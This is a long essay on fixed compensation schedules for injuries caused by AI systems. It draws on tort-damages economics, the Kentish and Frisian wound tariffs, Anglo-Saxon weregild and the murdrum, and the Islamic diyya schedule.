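# Fixed damages tariffs for harms caused by AI systems: lessons from weregild, diyya and modern compensation schedules

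## How damages are set, and what a fixed tariff changes

A damages tariff, or schedule, is a legal list that fixes in advance the sum an injured person gets for each kind of injury. Under a tariff, a person who loses an eye receives the amount listed for an eye, and no court assesses what the eye was worth to that person. Early Germanic codes set prices for wounds alongside weregild, the price of a person's life, which a killer owed to the victim's kin. Islamic law has a fixed compensation for death and bodily injury called diyya. Modern legal systems use tariffs only in some areas and otherwise leave the sum to a judge or jury.

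AI systems have injured people on roads and in factories, and have harmed others' finances or reputations. These people mostly have to rely on ordinary tort law, which lets someone who suffers a wrongful injury claim money from whoever caused it. A fixed tariff would change less of that process than one might expect, and whether it could improve on tort law depends on which part it changes.

### How a court arrives at a sum

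In an ordinary case the claimant must first establish a ground of liability. This is usually negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. For some activities the law imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not the defendant was careless. The claimant must also prove causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct or product led to the injury. The court values the loss only after the claimant has proved both.

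At this last stage, the court aims to return the claimant to the position they would have been in if the wrong had never happened, which *Perspectives on the Future of Tort Damages* calls the "rightful position". Medical bills and lost wages are fairly easy to add up, but pain and fear are harder to value because there are no receipts for them. The court values the actual victim's loss, however unusual. In the standard example, given by Shavell (2002) in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, someone who injures a person with hemophilia pays for everything the hemophilia made worse.

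In the United States, juries usually set the amount for pain and suffering, with very little guidance. Avraham (2006), in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, quotes a model instruction that gives jurors only one standard, their "collective enlightened conscience". Nobody may tell them what other juries awarded in comparable cases. Blumstein (2005), in *Making the System Work Better*, compares the task to appraising a house without knowing what similar houses sold for.

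A tariff replaces only this valuation. Suppose a statute fixed damages of $20,000 for a wrist broken by an AI system. The claimant would no longer have to argue about how much the injury is worth, but would still need a rule that makes somebody liable and proof that the system caused the break.

Those are often the harder parts with AI. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* that under English law there is generally no negligence unless some human ought to have noticed that something was wrong. Developers design many AI systems so that no human has to watch them. An error for which a human professional would owe damages may therefore leave no one liable when software makes it.

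Several parties may also be candidates for liability, and a fixed tariff does not determine which of them must pay. In 2024 a robotic arm in a German car plant misjudged the orientation of a component and injured a line operator. Shaik (2026) reports in *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* that six parties denied liability: the arm's maker, the vendor of the vision model, the system integrator, the plant operator, the component supplier, and an insurer whose policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors".

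Even when everyone agrees on the size of the loss, the victim's payment can depend on how fault is divided. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, includes a shared-fault rule with this effect. Suppose a blameless victim has lost $100,000, the company that deployed the AI system has money, and the person who used it has none. The victim can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer if it bears 51 percent of the fault, but only $50,000 if it bears 50 percent. A tariff would not remove this difference unless its drafters also wrote a rule on shared fault.

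A fixed tariff can be adopted with or without strict liability. Many schedules are combined with strict liability, or with a fund that pays regardless of fault, so it is easy to credit the fixed sums with effects that come from those rules. Soyer and Tettenborn propose strict liability for death and personal injury from AI, and courts could still value each loss individually under such a rule. A legislature could also attach a tariff to ordinary negligence, but then most of the people Soyer and Tettenborn worry about would still get nothing.

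### Five choices in any schedule

Anyone drafting a tariff has to settle five things besides the amounts: what unit to count, how to grade harms, whether the sum is a floor, a ceiling or the exclusive remedy, who pays, and who receives the money.

The law multiplies the fixed sum by the number of counted units, which might be injuries, people or violations of a statute. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes statutory damages in US copyright law, where the unit is a copied work, however much of it the copier used. When one system affects millions of people or works, the choice of unit can matter far more than the sum.

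Grading means deciding how finely to divide injuries, and by what measure. American researchers often use a nine-point scale from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which runs from purely emotional injury at one to death at nine. Grade six includes deafness and the loss of a limb, an eye or one kidney, though most people would not consider losing a kidney and losing their hearing equally bad. Adding grades partly fixes this, but it gives the parties more boundaries to dispute, and some injuries will always be missing from the list. Injuries can also be graded by formula. Avraham proposes that juries multiply the plaintiff's medical costs by a figure that depends on age, with freedom to depart from the result.

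A floor sets the least a victim can get, with more for those who can prove a larger loss, while a ceiling sets the most. Many US states have ceilings on pain-and-suffering awards. Avraham objects that these leave small claims untouched while cutting the awards of people with brain damage or paralysis. A jury that dislikes the ceiling can also get around it by raising its figure for economic loss.

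An exclusive sum is the only money an injured person can receive. Workers' compensation, the American insurance system for injuries at work, comes close to this. It pays set benefits without proof of fault, and in exchange the worker generally gives up the right to sue the employer. *Economic Analysis of Workplace Injuries* (2005), a Princeton dissertation, compares workers' compensation with the tort system, using data from Texas, the only state that does not make workers' compensation mandatory. Average payments were substantially higher in the tort system, but only workers with an abnormally low aversion to risk would prefer it. People may therefore value a smaller payment they can count on more than a larger one they might never receive.

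The injurer, an insurer, a fund financed by a levy on an industry, or the state could pay the damages. *Acting with AI* (2026) separates the question of who pays from the question of who is responsible and why, and warns that insurance encourages carelessness unless liability depends on what the firm did to check and constrain its system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that because companies develop AI mostly for profit, a state-backed scheme could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies keep the profits.

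The payment can go to the victim, the victim's family or the state. Weregild went to the victim's kin. A regulator's fine normally goes to the treasury, which may be a good way to punish a company but doesn't compensate the person it hurt.

### The case for fixed sums

The best-known modern argument for scheduling is *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989), by Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein. They sorted jury awards in personal injury cases from Florida and Kansas City by the nine-point severity scale. Worse injuries got more money on average, and severity was the best single predictor of an award. By Avraham's account, it explained about 40 percent of the variance in awards. But awards varied enormously within a single grade. Those for the gravest permanent injuries ran from about $147,000 to $18.1 million, a factor of more than 120. Adding every other factor the researchers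 could observe, including the victim's age, raised the explained share to only 60 percent, as Blumstein later recalled.

Blumstein concedes that some of the remaining 40 percent is probably justified in ways that outside researchers cannot see. Avraham lists several innocent causes. Studies often ignore age, though a twenty-year-old may face sixty years of pain where a sixty-year-old faces twenty. States give their juries different instructions, and small juries produce more scattered awards than large ones. So the 120-fold range overstates the arbitrariness, and nobody knows by how much. But Avraham also cites research in which the victim's race and gender affected awards, which is harder to defend.

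Some of the inequality is deliberate. Damages include lost earnings, so injuring a high earner costs more than injuring a low earner. Dominioni (2018), in *Biased Damage Awards*, argues that this gives injurers a reason to steer risk toward disadvantaged people, and that American courts make it worse when they use tables of wages and life expectancy broken down by race and gender. A flat sum removes this incentive, but it underpays anyone whose lost earnings exceed it. A drafter might reasonably set a fixed sum for pain and require victims to prove their lost wages.

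Litigation is also expensive. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* reports that victims who file claims receive on average 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the US tort system, with the other 54 going to lawyers and insurance expenses. In state workers' compensation programs the comparable overhead is about 20 percent, though that figure leaves out some spending. An AI tariff added to negligence law would not save the whole difference, because workers' compensation also avoids disputes over fault, and those would remain. Fixed sums do save the cost of proving and negotiating amounts, along with some delay. They should also make settlement easier, since lawyers who know what a case is worth have less to disagree about, though Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein thought the effect of uncertainty on settlement needed more analysis.

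Insurers charge what Avraham calls an "ambiguity premium" on top of the expected cost when they are unsure how likely a loss is or how large it will be. AI has little claims history, and Soyer and Tettenborn worry that the wrong liability rule could make developers essentially uninsurable. A tariff would fix the cost of each claim but leave the number of claims as uncertain as before. The number is probably the bigger worry for underwriters when a system could make the same mistake in ten thousand places on the same afternoon.

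Bovbjerg and his co-authors wanted something less rigid than a list of single prices. They opposed one flat cap and proposed, among other things, a set of floors and ceilings that varied with the severity of the injury and the victim's age. Avraham replied that such ranges would narrow the spread of awards without making the amounts right, and that setting the ranges would be hard. Consistency alone is not enough, since a country could treat every victim alike by abolishing tort law. No state had adopted the scheme when Avraham wrote.

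### When an average sum deters as well as an exact one

One way to judge a damages amount is by how it affects the behavior of the people who might have to pay it. As a matter of simple arithmetic, a sum can be wrong in nearly every individual case and still give them the right incentives.

In Shavell's example, an injurer who takes no care has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. Four accidents in five cause a loss of 100, and one in five causes a loss of 500, so the average loss is 180 per accident and the expected loss is 18. An injurer who must pay the exact loss each time therefore expects to pay 18. If the court cannot tell small losses from large ones and charges 180 every time, the injurer still expects to pay 18, because the overcharges for small losses offset the undercharges for large ones. Either way, the injurer saves money by taking any precaution that removes the risk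 for less than 18. A cap of 100 on every award undercharges for large losses without any offsetting overcharge, so the expected payment falls to 10 and the injurer no longer saves money by taking precautions that cost between 10 and 18.

This claim is only about deterrence. The victim who lost 500 still gets only 180, and someone else's profit of 80 does nothing to make up that victim's shortfall.

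Kaplow and Shavell (1996) generalized this point in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*. Exact damages can change an injurer's precautions only if the injurer knows, when choosing them, how large the harm is likely to be. To the extent that injurers lack this knowledge, accuracy has no social value as a deterrent. Litigants still often spend too much on proving damages, because each side gains by moving the figure in its own direction. This is a strong argument for a tariff, but it holds only to the extent that injurers can't predict the size of the harm, and an AI tariff could go wrong where they can.

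Suppose a firm's AI system causes ten accidents a year, and a $60,000 precaution would prevent five of them. The firm is strictly liable, and every victim collects damages.

| | Tariff of $20,000, true average loss of $20,000 | Tariff of $10,000, true average loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Payments the firm avoids | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Losses society avoids | $100,000 | $500,000 |
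| What the firm does | Takes the precaution | Refuses it |

In the left-hand column, the tariff matches the true average loss, so the firm makes the choice that is best for society without a court having to measure any individual loss. In the right-hand column, the firm would have to spend $60,000 to save $50,000, so it declines, and the public bears $500,000 of avoidable harm.

More generally, the firm buys a precaution when it costs less than the tariff times the number of accidents it prevents, but society benefits from any precaution that costs less than the true loss times that number. In this example the firm acts at any tariff above $12,000, so the drafters have some room for error. But the firm will refuse precautions whose cost falls between the two thresholds. With a $10,000 tariff and a $100,000 loss, that means any precaution that prevents five accidents and costs between $50,000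 and $500,000.

The $10,000 figure could be an accurate average for all the firms the schedule covers and still be far too low for one of them. Most might run scheduling assistants whose errors cost little, while one sells software that sets drug doses. The argument fails because that firm knows its errors are far worse than the average. A tariff can also be too high. If a firm's accidents cost $2,000 each and the tariff is $20,000, the firm will spend $60,000 to prevent five accidents that would have caused $10,000 of harm in total.

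AI companies surely vary in how much they know about their own harms. The developer of a general chatbot may have little idea which conversation will end badly or how badly, and for that developer an average sum could work well. A hospital that installs dosing software knows quite a lot about the harm it could do. Finer grading helps, because separate entries for separate kinds of injury shrink the gap between any one firm's harms and the average for its entry. Accurate damages also give uninformed injurers a reason to learn about their risks before acting, as Kaplow and Shavell note. A firm that owes $10,000 per injury, regardless of severity, has less reason to find out how serious its injuries are, and with a new technology that research is worth having.

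Shavell argues that when part of a loss is hard to measure and probably small, a simple table or formula is better than ignoring it or litigating it. If that part is probably large, as with the death of a young child, he thinks courts should try to estimate it, because a token figure could seriously weaken the incentive to take care.

### How rarely AI harms are compensated

The example above assumed that every victim collects. If only some do, the firm expects to pay proportionally less per accident. At $20,000 per accident, the $60,000 precaution stops paying for itself once fewer than three in five victims collect. Payment rates for AI harms appear to be far lower than that, although the evidence is thin.

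The broadest count comes from *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025). It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-run collection of incidents involving AI and automation. The researchers used a subset of 200 incidents with some substantial response to list ten kinds of response, ranging from public outcry to changes in the law. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the summary and linked articles for each incident and mark which responses occurred.

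Compensation was provided in 65 incidents (6.13 percent), in 53 of them by AI companies. By contrast, those responsible made a public statement in 51 percent of incidents, and somebody started legal action in about 17 percent. The sums had no visible pattern. A Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation had suffered from autocomplete suggestions, while a background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people harmed by inaccurate reports.

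The 6.13 percent is a share of incidents, and one incident may involve a single person or a million, so it can't be used to estimate the share of victims who get paid. Some incidents probably involved no injury that a court would compensate, and many lawsuits were still running. The repository draws mostly on news reports, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this favors high-profile cases and can miss private responses. A confidential settlement would be easy to overlook. The coding also introduces some error. The model's coding matched that of human coders 87 percent of the time on which actions had occurred, but that check covered 200 incidents, about 20 for each kind of response, which is a small sample for judging accuracy on a rare category. The true rate could easily be twice the reported one, though that would still be low.

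Several existing proposals to pay more of these victims come close to a tariff but are not one. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) would have insurers pay the users of AI legal services whenever an error falls into a predetermined category, with no proof of fault. The categories are fixed, but the insurer still assesses the harm each time, so the payments are not fixed. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) draws on victim compensation funds like the one set up after the September 11 attacks, which tend to pay flat awards outside tort law. It acknowledges that tailoring each award to the circumstances is fairer but takes time and money. Yet one fund it describes would pay for injuries and deaths in full, which would require someone to value each loss.

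In writing on Islamic law, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* examines who should be liable for harm caused by an AI system, given that the system has no legal capacity. Samudin (2021), in *Kaedah Harmonisasi dalam Penetapan Nilai Ganti Rugi Berasaskan Diat*, proposes compensation values based on diyya for road accidents in Malaysia. Nobody appears to have worked out a tariff for AI injuries on the model of weregild. For now, anyone designing one has to draw on schedules that lawmakers wrote for other injuries and on AI liability proposals that do not set amounts.

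## Weregild: the injury tariffs of early medieval Europe

Between about 500 and 900, kings in what are now France, Germany, the Netherlands and England issued laws that consist largely of prices for wrongs, including weregilds for killings and set sums for wounds. The code of Æthelberht, a king of Kent, dates from about 600 and is the oldest surviving text in English. Simpson's *The Laws of Ethelbert* (1981) counts about forty of its ninety clauses as dealing with violence to the body, starting at the hair and ending at the toenails.

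The only manuscript dates from about five hundred years after the king, but the sums are probably genuine. According to the Ames Foundation's *English Legal History Seminar*, Lisi Oliver, who edited the code, found archaic wording in it that no forger after the ninth century could have known. A copyist may still have got a few numerals wrong.

### The prices in Kent

The sums below follow Oliver's (2002) translation in *Æthelberht's "Code"* and apply to free people. They are in Kentish shillings, gold coins worth twenty sceattas each.

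| Injury | Shillings |
|---|---|
| Death | 100 |
| Eye gouged out | 50 |
| Foot struck off | 50 |
| Thumb | 20 |
| Forefinger | 9 |
| Middle finger | 4 |
| Ring finger | 6 |
| Little finger | 11 |
| Big toe | 10 |
| Any other toe | Half the price of the matching finger |
| Each of the four front teeth | 6 |
| The next tooth along, and the one after it | 4 and 3 |
| Any other tooth | 1 |
| Thumbnail | 3 |
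| Any other fingernail | 1 |

The list has no entry for a whole hand, but the payments for the thumb and fingers add up to 50 shillings, the same as for a foot or an eye. Whoever set these sums probably first valued a hand at half the payment for a life, then divided that amount among the thumb and fingers.

Deafness in one ear cost 25 shillings and the loss of the outer ear only 12, which suggests that the drafters cared more about lost function than disfigurement. They also set payments for humiliation, such as 50 sceattas for seizing someone by the hair, two and a half times the payment for a back tooth. The highest payment for a wound was three weregilds, for destroying a man's genitals. Christopher Monk, whose translation appears in the Kent Archaeological Society's *Æthelberht's Code, c.600 CE*, suggests that this compensated the victim for the children he would no longer have.

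Suppose one freeman attacks another. He owes 20 shillings for cutting off a thumb, 6 for breaking an arm, 12 for knocking out two front teeth, 12 for stabbing him twice through the thigh, and 30 sceattas, or one and a half shillings, for a bruise where clothing doesn't cover it. The total is 51.5 shillings, slightly more than half the weregild for killing him. Monk reads an obscure clause about a wounded person who "becomes healed" as a charge for medical fees, which would add another 30 shillings if the victim had treatment.

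The code contains no rule for adding up wounds in different places. But attackers paid for each thrust, gash and bruise, however many one fight produced, so the natural reading is that the payments were added together.

The list also set no maximum on the total owed for several injuries. An attacker who took both of a man's eyes and both of his feet owed 200 shillings, but if he killed the man he owed 100 to the kin and 50 to the king. Read literally, the list gave someone who had begun such an attack a reason to kill the victim. Any modern schedule that adds up a payment for each injury has the same flaw if the total can exceed the payment for death.

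In one place the drafters set no fixed sum. A broken thigh cost 12 shillings, but if the victim became lame, "friends must arbitrate". The Old English word for "friends" can also mean kinsmen, and Oliver finds it unclear whether these were the victim's own people or representatives whom both sides chose. Simpson reads the clause as the one point where the lawmakers gave up. Monk suggests, more charitably, that a lame man might need a crutch and so lose the use of an arm as well, and the parties would have to work out what that was worth. Either way, the code had a procedure for a harm that varied too much for a fixed sum, and a modern schedule would need one too.

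The code also divided payments among several wrongdoers. The first person to break into a house owed 6 shillings, the second owed 3 and each person after that owed 1. Someone who supplied the weapons for a highway robbery owed 6 shillings, or 20 if the robber killed the victim. In the German car plant where a robotic arm injured an operator, six parties each denied liability. Lawmakers can settle such disputes in advance by listing each party's share alongside the sums, although they would need to know what kinds of parties to expect.

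### Grading the wound and grading the person

Around 785, the law of Frisia, on the North Sea coast, set compensation for a skull wound by its depth. The attacker owed 12 solidi for piercing the bone, 18 if the blow touched the membrane underneath and 24 if it exposed the brain. These figures appear in a psychological study by Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025), *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions about the value of body parts*. The textual evidence is thin, since the earliest surviving copy of the Frisian law is a book printed in 1557, according to Bibliotheca legum's *Lex Frisionum*.

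English kings graded skull injuries in a similar way. Æthelberht set the sums at 10 and 20 shillings, and Alfred, king of Wessex in the late ninth century, set them at 15 and 30. Oliver (2010), in *Æthelberht's and Alfred's Two Skulls*, argues that the lower sum was for breaking the outer of the skull's two layers of bone and the higher for breaking both. In the 2002 edition, Oliver had taken the outer layer to be the scalp. If the victim died, the attacker owed the full weregild instead.

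Wound depth was a convenient measure because bystanders could check it and nobody had to predict how the victim would fare. But two people with equally deep wounds received the same sum even if one recovered and the other had seizures for life.

The Kentish injury list makes no distinction of rank among free people, and a separate clause sets compensation for a maiden at the same level as a free man's. The price of a life, however, depended on rank. Killing a freedman, who stood between slave and free, cost 80, 60 or 40 shillings depending on his class. A list from northern England, which Monk translates in the Kent Archaeological Society's *Laws of the Northumbrians, mid-10th century*, covers much higher ranks. It gives amounts in thrymsas, coins worth about three pence each.

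| Person killed | Weregild in thrymsas |
|---|---|
| King | 30,000 |
| Atheling (a prince of the royal family) | 15,000 |
| Bishop or ealdorman (the highest nobleman) | 8,000 |
| Hold or high-reeve (senior officials) | 4,000 |
| Priest or thegn (a lord's or king's aristocratic servant) | 2,000 |
| Ceorl (the lowest rank of freeman) | 266 |

A king's life therefore cost as much as those of about 113 ceorls. Half of the king's price went to his family and half to the people, who had lost their protector. Landholding could raise a man's price, and a ceorl with five hides of land (a hide was a unit for assessing tax and service) counted as a thegn if he was killed. A ceorl who owned a helmet, a mail coat and a gold-hilted sword but lacked the land still counted as a ceorl. Ethnicity also affected the price. A ceorl's was 200 Mercian shillings, and a free but landless Welshman's was 70. Leyendecker's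 *The Punishment of servi in Merovingian and Carolingian Legal Texts* gives the Frankish prices as 200 solidi for a free Frank, 100 for a Roman and 30 for a slave.

People used the same scale for revenge. In Mercia, the kingdom of the English Midlands, a nobleman's weregild was 1,200 shillings, six times a ceorl's. According to a text in the Kent Archaeological Society's *Concerning the Mercian Oath, early-11th-century*, his kin had fully avenged him once they had killed six ceorls. The money prices may well have started as a conversion of this older way of counting deaths.

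### Who paid and who received

The killer was the first person liable. In Kent he owed 20 shillings at the open grave and had to finish paying the weregild within forty nights. A separate payment of 50 shillings compensated the king as lord. If the killer left the country, his own kin owed half the weregild. In Herefordshire at the time of the Norman Conquest, someone who killed a thegn's man paid 10 shillings to the dead man's lord, according to Herefordshire Council's *Crime and punishment during the Norman Conquest*.

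The law of the Salian Franks, which dates from around 500, prescribes a ritual for killers who could not pay what they owed (*Salic Law*, Internet Medieval Sourcebook). The killer handed over all his property and brought twelve sworn witnesses to confirm that he had nothing more, "neither above the earth nor under it". He then collected dust from the four corners of his house, stood on the threshold facing inward, and threw the dust over his shoulder onto his nearest relative. This passed the debt to close kin on his father's and mother's sides. If they could not pay and nobody else came forward, he forfeited his life.

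Kin liability put more wealth behind each debt, much as insurance does today, and gave a violent man's relatives a reason to restrain him before he killed someone. But it also made people pay who had done nothing wrong. Islamic law likewise makes a killer's kin pay in some cases.

English kings later loosened the obligation. Under Edmund, in the 940s, the killer alone faced the feud unless he paid the full weregild within twelve months, with his friends' help if he could get it. His kin could escape the feud if they disowned him and gave him neither food nor protection. This was fairer to the relatives, but it left the victim's family fewer people to collect from.

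### When nobody knew who the killer was

A tariff doesn't help a family that doesn't know who owes it money. After 1066, English people killed Normans in reprisal, and the killers' neighbors had little reason to name them. The Norman kings responded with the murdrum, a fine on the district.

Under the rules in the Kent Archaeological Society's *Articles of William I, 1066-1087 AD*, a lord had five days to seize the killer. If he failed, he owed the king 46 marks of silver, and if he could not pay it all, the whole hundred (a local district with its own court) paid the rest. The Latin does not make clear which lord is meant. The Constitution Society's *William I* interprets him as the killer's lord, who would almost certainly have been English.

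By the early twelfth century, the deadline was seven days and the money was split in fixed shares, according to the Constitution Society's *Excerpts from the "Laws of Henry I"*. The king took 40 marks and the dead man's relatives took 6, or 13 percent. If the relatives could not produce an accuser, their 6 marks went to whoever proved who the killer was. This was poor compensation, but it may have worked better as a way to make a district hand over a killer. O'Brien (1996), in *From Mordoor to Murdrum*, argues that the fine originated before the Conquest and that the Normans revived it.

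The fine applied only when the victim was a foreigner, so districts soon tried to avoid it by proving that the corpse was English, a procedure known as proving "englishry". ORB's *Custumal* describes this procedure and a royal charter of 1194 that exempted the citizens of Norwich altogether. The people of Kent were still objecting to the procedure in 1313.

A levy on AI companies for untraceable harms would resemble the murdrum, since firms would pay for injuries that other firms had caused. They would presumably spend money to show that a harm fell outside the levy, as the hundreds did. Such a levy might lack one advantage of the murdrum, because villagers could often find out who had killed a stranger in their own fields, whereas one AI developer usually can't see what another's system has done. Islamic law also provides for payment when the killer is unknown.

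### Wrongs that money could not settle

Lawmakers did not allow every offense to be settled with money. *Compensation and its exceptions in Old Frisian* (2020) explains that the Old Frisian statutes gave people a right to end a feud by paying compensation, with some exceptions. In England, Alfred wrote that Christian synods had let lords accept money for "almost every misdeed at the first offence". Simpson infers that repeat offenders could expect no mercy. The main exception even for a first offense was treachery against one's lord. The laws of Alfred's grandson Æthelstan, which Monk translates in *Æthelstan's Grately Code, c.926-c.930*, also list this treachery, along with offenses such as arson and secret killing by witchcraft.

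Theft was a borderline case. Under Ine, king of Wessex around 690, a captured thief was either executed or saved his life by paying his own weregild. In Kent at about the same time, the kin of someone killed while stealing received nothing.

Paying the immediate victim would not have repaired the damage from any of these acts. A lord whose men could betray him for a known fee would have had trouble keeping followers. Any tariff that a rich wrongdoer can afford has the same problem, because the listed sum starts to work like a license fee. Lawmakers who adopted an AI tariff would probably still want criminal penalties for people who deliberately use a system to hurt someone.

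### Whether anyone paid these sums

Historians disagree about how far people followed the tariffs. Simpson argues that Æthelberht's list was a recommendation. In seventh-century Kent the accepted response to a killing was to kill someone in return, and kin who failed to do so lost honor. Later laws still treat revenge as legitimate, and more than three centuries after Æthelberht, King Edmund was regulating the feud because he could not stop it. Simpson concludes that the early lists cannot have been compulsory, and that churchmen promoted them to persuade people that accepting money instead of taking revenge was no sin. A fixed figure helped because haggling between two armed families was dangerous.

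Simpson also suspects that the sums were too high to pay. If a Kentish shilling was worth a cow, as historians commonly suppose, a weregild was worth a hundred cows. Many killers may have settled for less or gone into debt slavery, though Simpson admits that nobody can tell what happened. Some entries must rarely have been used. The Frisian tariff set 24 solidi for a wound through the membranes of the brain, but Oliver quotes the historian Stanley Rubin, who found it "almost inconceivable" that people at that time survived such wounds.

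The monk Bede did report, in about 731, that the people of Kent still observed Æthelberht's laws. But he lived at the other end of England and admired the king for becoming a Christian.

Better evidence that courts used injury tariffs comes from later medieval Frisia, where the lists multiplied from the thirteenth century on. Nijdam's study of these lists, *Lichaam, eer en recht in middeleeuws Friesland* (2008), describes a court registrar who apparently decided what type of wound a plaintiff had and recorded it. A defendant who lost usually paid in three installments over a year, but Nijdam finds that courts left much of the enforcement to the plaintiff and that the Frisians kept feuding.

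Tariffs therefore do not seem to have replaced the feud, at least for several centuries. At the time of the Norman Conquest, Welsh custom in Archenfield, on the Herefordshire border, still let a dead man's relatives plunder the killer and his kin and burn their houses until about midday on the day after the killing. The king took a third of the plunder. Churchmen also expected both vengeance and payment to continue. A handbook of penances from the later seventh century, under the name of Archbishop Theodore, set seven or ten years of penance for killing to avenge a relative, and halved it if the avenger paid the legal price. A tariff gave families a figure to settle on when they were willing to settle, and the threat of violence was a large part of why they were willing.

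Someone injured by an AI system can threaten a lawsuit instead of a feud. If the suit would fail because no one is liable, a company has little reason to pay the listed sum voluntarily.

### Whether people agree on what a body part is worth

Wee and colleagues tested whether lists of prices for body parts merely reflect the societies that produced them. They compared five legal codes with each other and with the opinions of ordinary people. The two medieval codes are Æthelberht's and the Guta lag, a law from the Baltic island of Gotland dating from about 1220. The other three are modern workers' compensation schedules from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

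The researchers recruited 614 people online, 306 in the United States and 308 in India. They excluded anyone who failed a bot check or an attention check, or who had studied medicine or law at college level. This left 509 people, 282 in the United States and 227 in India. Each participant rated up to 39 items, such as one foot, both hands or the hearing in one ear, without seeing any of the legal sums.

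The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. The first group rated how hard it would be to function without each body part. The second rated how angry they would be at an acquaintance whose recklessness caused them to lose the part, and the third rated how grateful they would be to someone who restored it. The fourth imagined that they had caused an acquaintance's injury and rated the acquaintance's anger. The fifth imagined that they had repaired the injury and rated the acquaintance's gratitude. The sixth guessed prices in an imaginary market for body parts. The seventh acted as lawmakers and set compensation for workplace accidents.

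The five codes agreed closely. Correlations between pairs of codes averaged 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two codes' sums rise in perfect step, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.95. Nine of the ten were statistically significant. Lay opinion was also close to the law. When Americans took the role of lawmaker, their figures correlated with Indiana's actual payments at 0.86, and those of Indian participants correlated at 0.82. Across all seven conditions, ratings correlated with Æthelberht's sums, which date from about 600, at an average of 0.82 in the United States and 0.77 in India.

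Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since anyone would rank two hands above one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the items that involved more than one body part, and found a similar pattern. When they tested the five fingers separately, the results pointed the same way but were less often statistically significant, as expected with only five items to compare.

The study is evidence of agreement on which losses are worse than others and roughly by how much, but it does not settle how much compensation any of them deserves. If a legislature multiplied every sum in its schedule by ten, the schedule's correlations with the other codes would stay the same. The study also covers only bodily harm, so it gives no guidance on pricing a ruined reputation, a leaked medical record or a wrongly refused loan.

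Wee and colleagues acknowledge that five codes are a small sample. They wanted older and more varied ones, but many ancient codes list too few body parts or demand an eye for an eye, which is hard to convert into money. They also did not preregister the analysis of the Gotland law, so they treat it as exploratory. They think shared human psychology explains the agreement, but accept that the codes could have a common cultural ancestor or have converged independently. A common ancestor seems plausible for Kent and Gotland, which both belonged to the Germanic world.

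Agreement also doesn't prove that the valuations were accurate. The researchers know of no data on how much each body part contributes to a person's ability to function, and some valuations look distorted to them. They cite the Ripuarian Franks, who priced one eye at half a life, so a man blinded in both eyes received as much as his kin would have for his death. The Kentish price for an eye implies the same. The researchers suggest that blindness may have amounted to something like death in the seventh century, but a schedule that copied the ratio today would be hard to defend.

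The modern codes still resemble weregild in some ways. The Emirati schedule expresses each injury as a percentage of the sum for a death. The Korean schedule assigns each injury a number of days and multiplies it by the worker's average daily pay, so a manager who loses a thumb receives more than a lower-paid cleaner with the same injury. Although lawmakers no longer grade people by rank, basing compensation on pay can have a similar effect.

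### What the price list took for granted

The medieval tariffs worked best for wounds that other people could see. In Kent, the compensation for a bruise was 30 sceattas if it was outside the clothing and 20 if it was underneath. Nijdam notes that the Frisian lists concentrate on visible and disabling injuries and mostly leave out the internal organs. A hand crushed by a robot is the kind of injury these lists handled well, but they would be hard to apply to depression deepened by a chatbot because there is no wound to examine.

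The tariffs also depended on someone knowing about the injury and being able to demand payment. This was not always the victim. In Frisia only free men could bring a claim in court, and in Kent the payment for a servant's lost eye seems to have gone to the master. But someone always knew about an injury like that. Job applicants rejected by a faulty screening program may never learn of the mistake, and each may have lost only a small chance of being hired.

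Finally, the tariffs relied on the offender's relatives to help pay. A Frank could not replace his relatives to avoid paying, and the people he owed knew who they were. A company can put a risky AI product into a subsidiary with few assets, and its shareholders normally owe nothing beyond what they invested. Lawmakers could make the parent company liable, require insurance or set up an industry fund, any of which would partly replace the relatives as a source of payment. Without such a rule, nobody would have to pay the fixed sums owed to the victims of a bankrupt developer.

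## Diyya: the Islamic schedule and its use for AI injuries

Unlike weregild, diyya is still law in several countries, where courts order people to pay it for road deaths, medical errors and killings in fights. According to *A New Investigation into the Amount of Diya (Blood Money)*, an article on Iran's penal code, diyya covers unintentional harm, and also deliberate harm when retribution is not available. Most AI injuries are unintentional, so diyya is the part of Islamic law on killing and wounding that would normally apply.

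### The classical schedule

The full diyya for a life is a hundred camels. *Rules of Blood Money (Diyat)*, a Shia manual, lists six alternatives for a free Muslim man, including 200 cows or 1,000 sheep. Sunni jurists also gave the amount in coin, usually as 1,000 gold dinars. Hanafi jurists set the silver amount at 10,000 dirhams, while most jurists of the other three Sunni schools of law (Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) set it at 12,000.

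Payments for injuries, called arsh, are set as fractions of the full diyya paid for a death. The payment for losing an organ that the body has only one of is the full diyya, and the payment for losing one of a pair is half.

| Loss | Share of the full diyya |
|---|---|
| Nose, tongue or penis | All |
| Sight, hearing or reason | All |
| One eye, hand or foot | 1/2 |
| One eyelid | 1/4 |
| Any finger or toe | 1/10 |
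| Any tooth | 1/20 |
| Head wound that exposes the bone | 1/20 |
| Head wound that breaks the bone | 1/10 |
| Head wound that displaces the bone | 3/20 |
| Head wound that reaches the brain's membrane | 1/3 |
| Stab into the body cavity | 1/3 |

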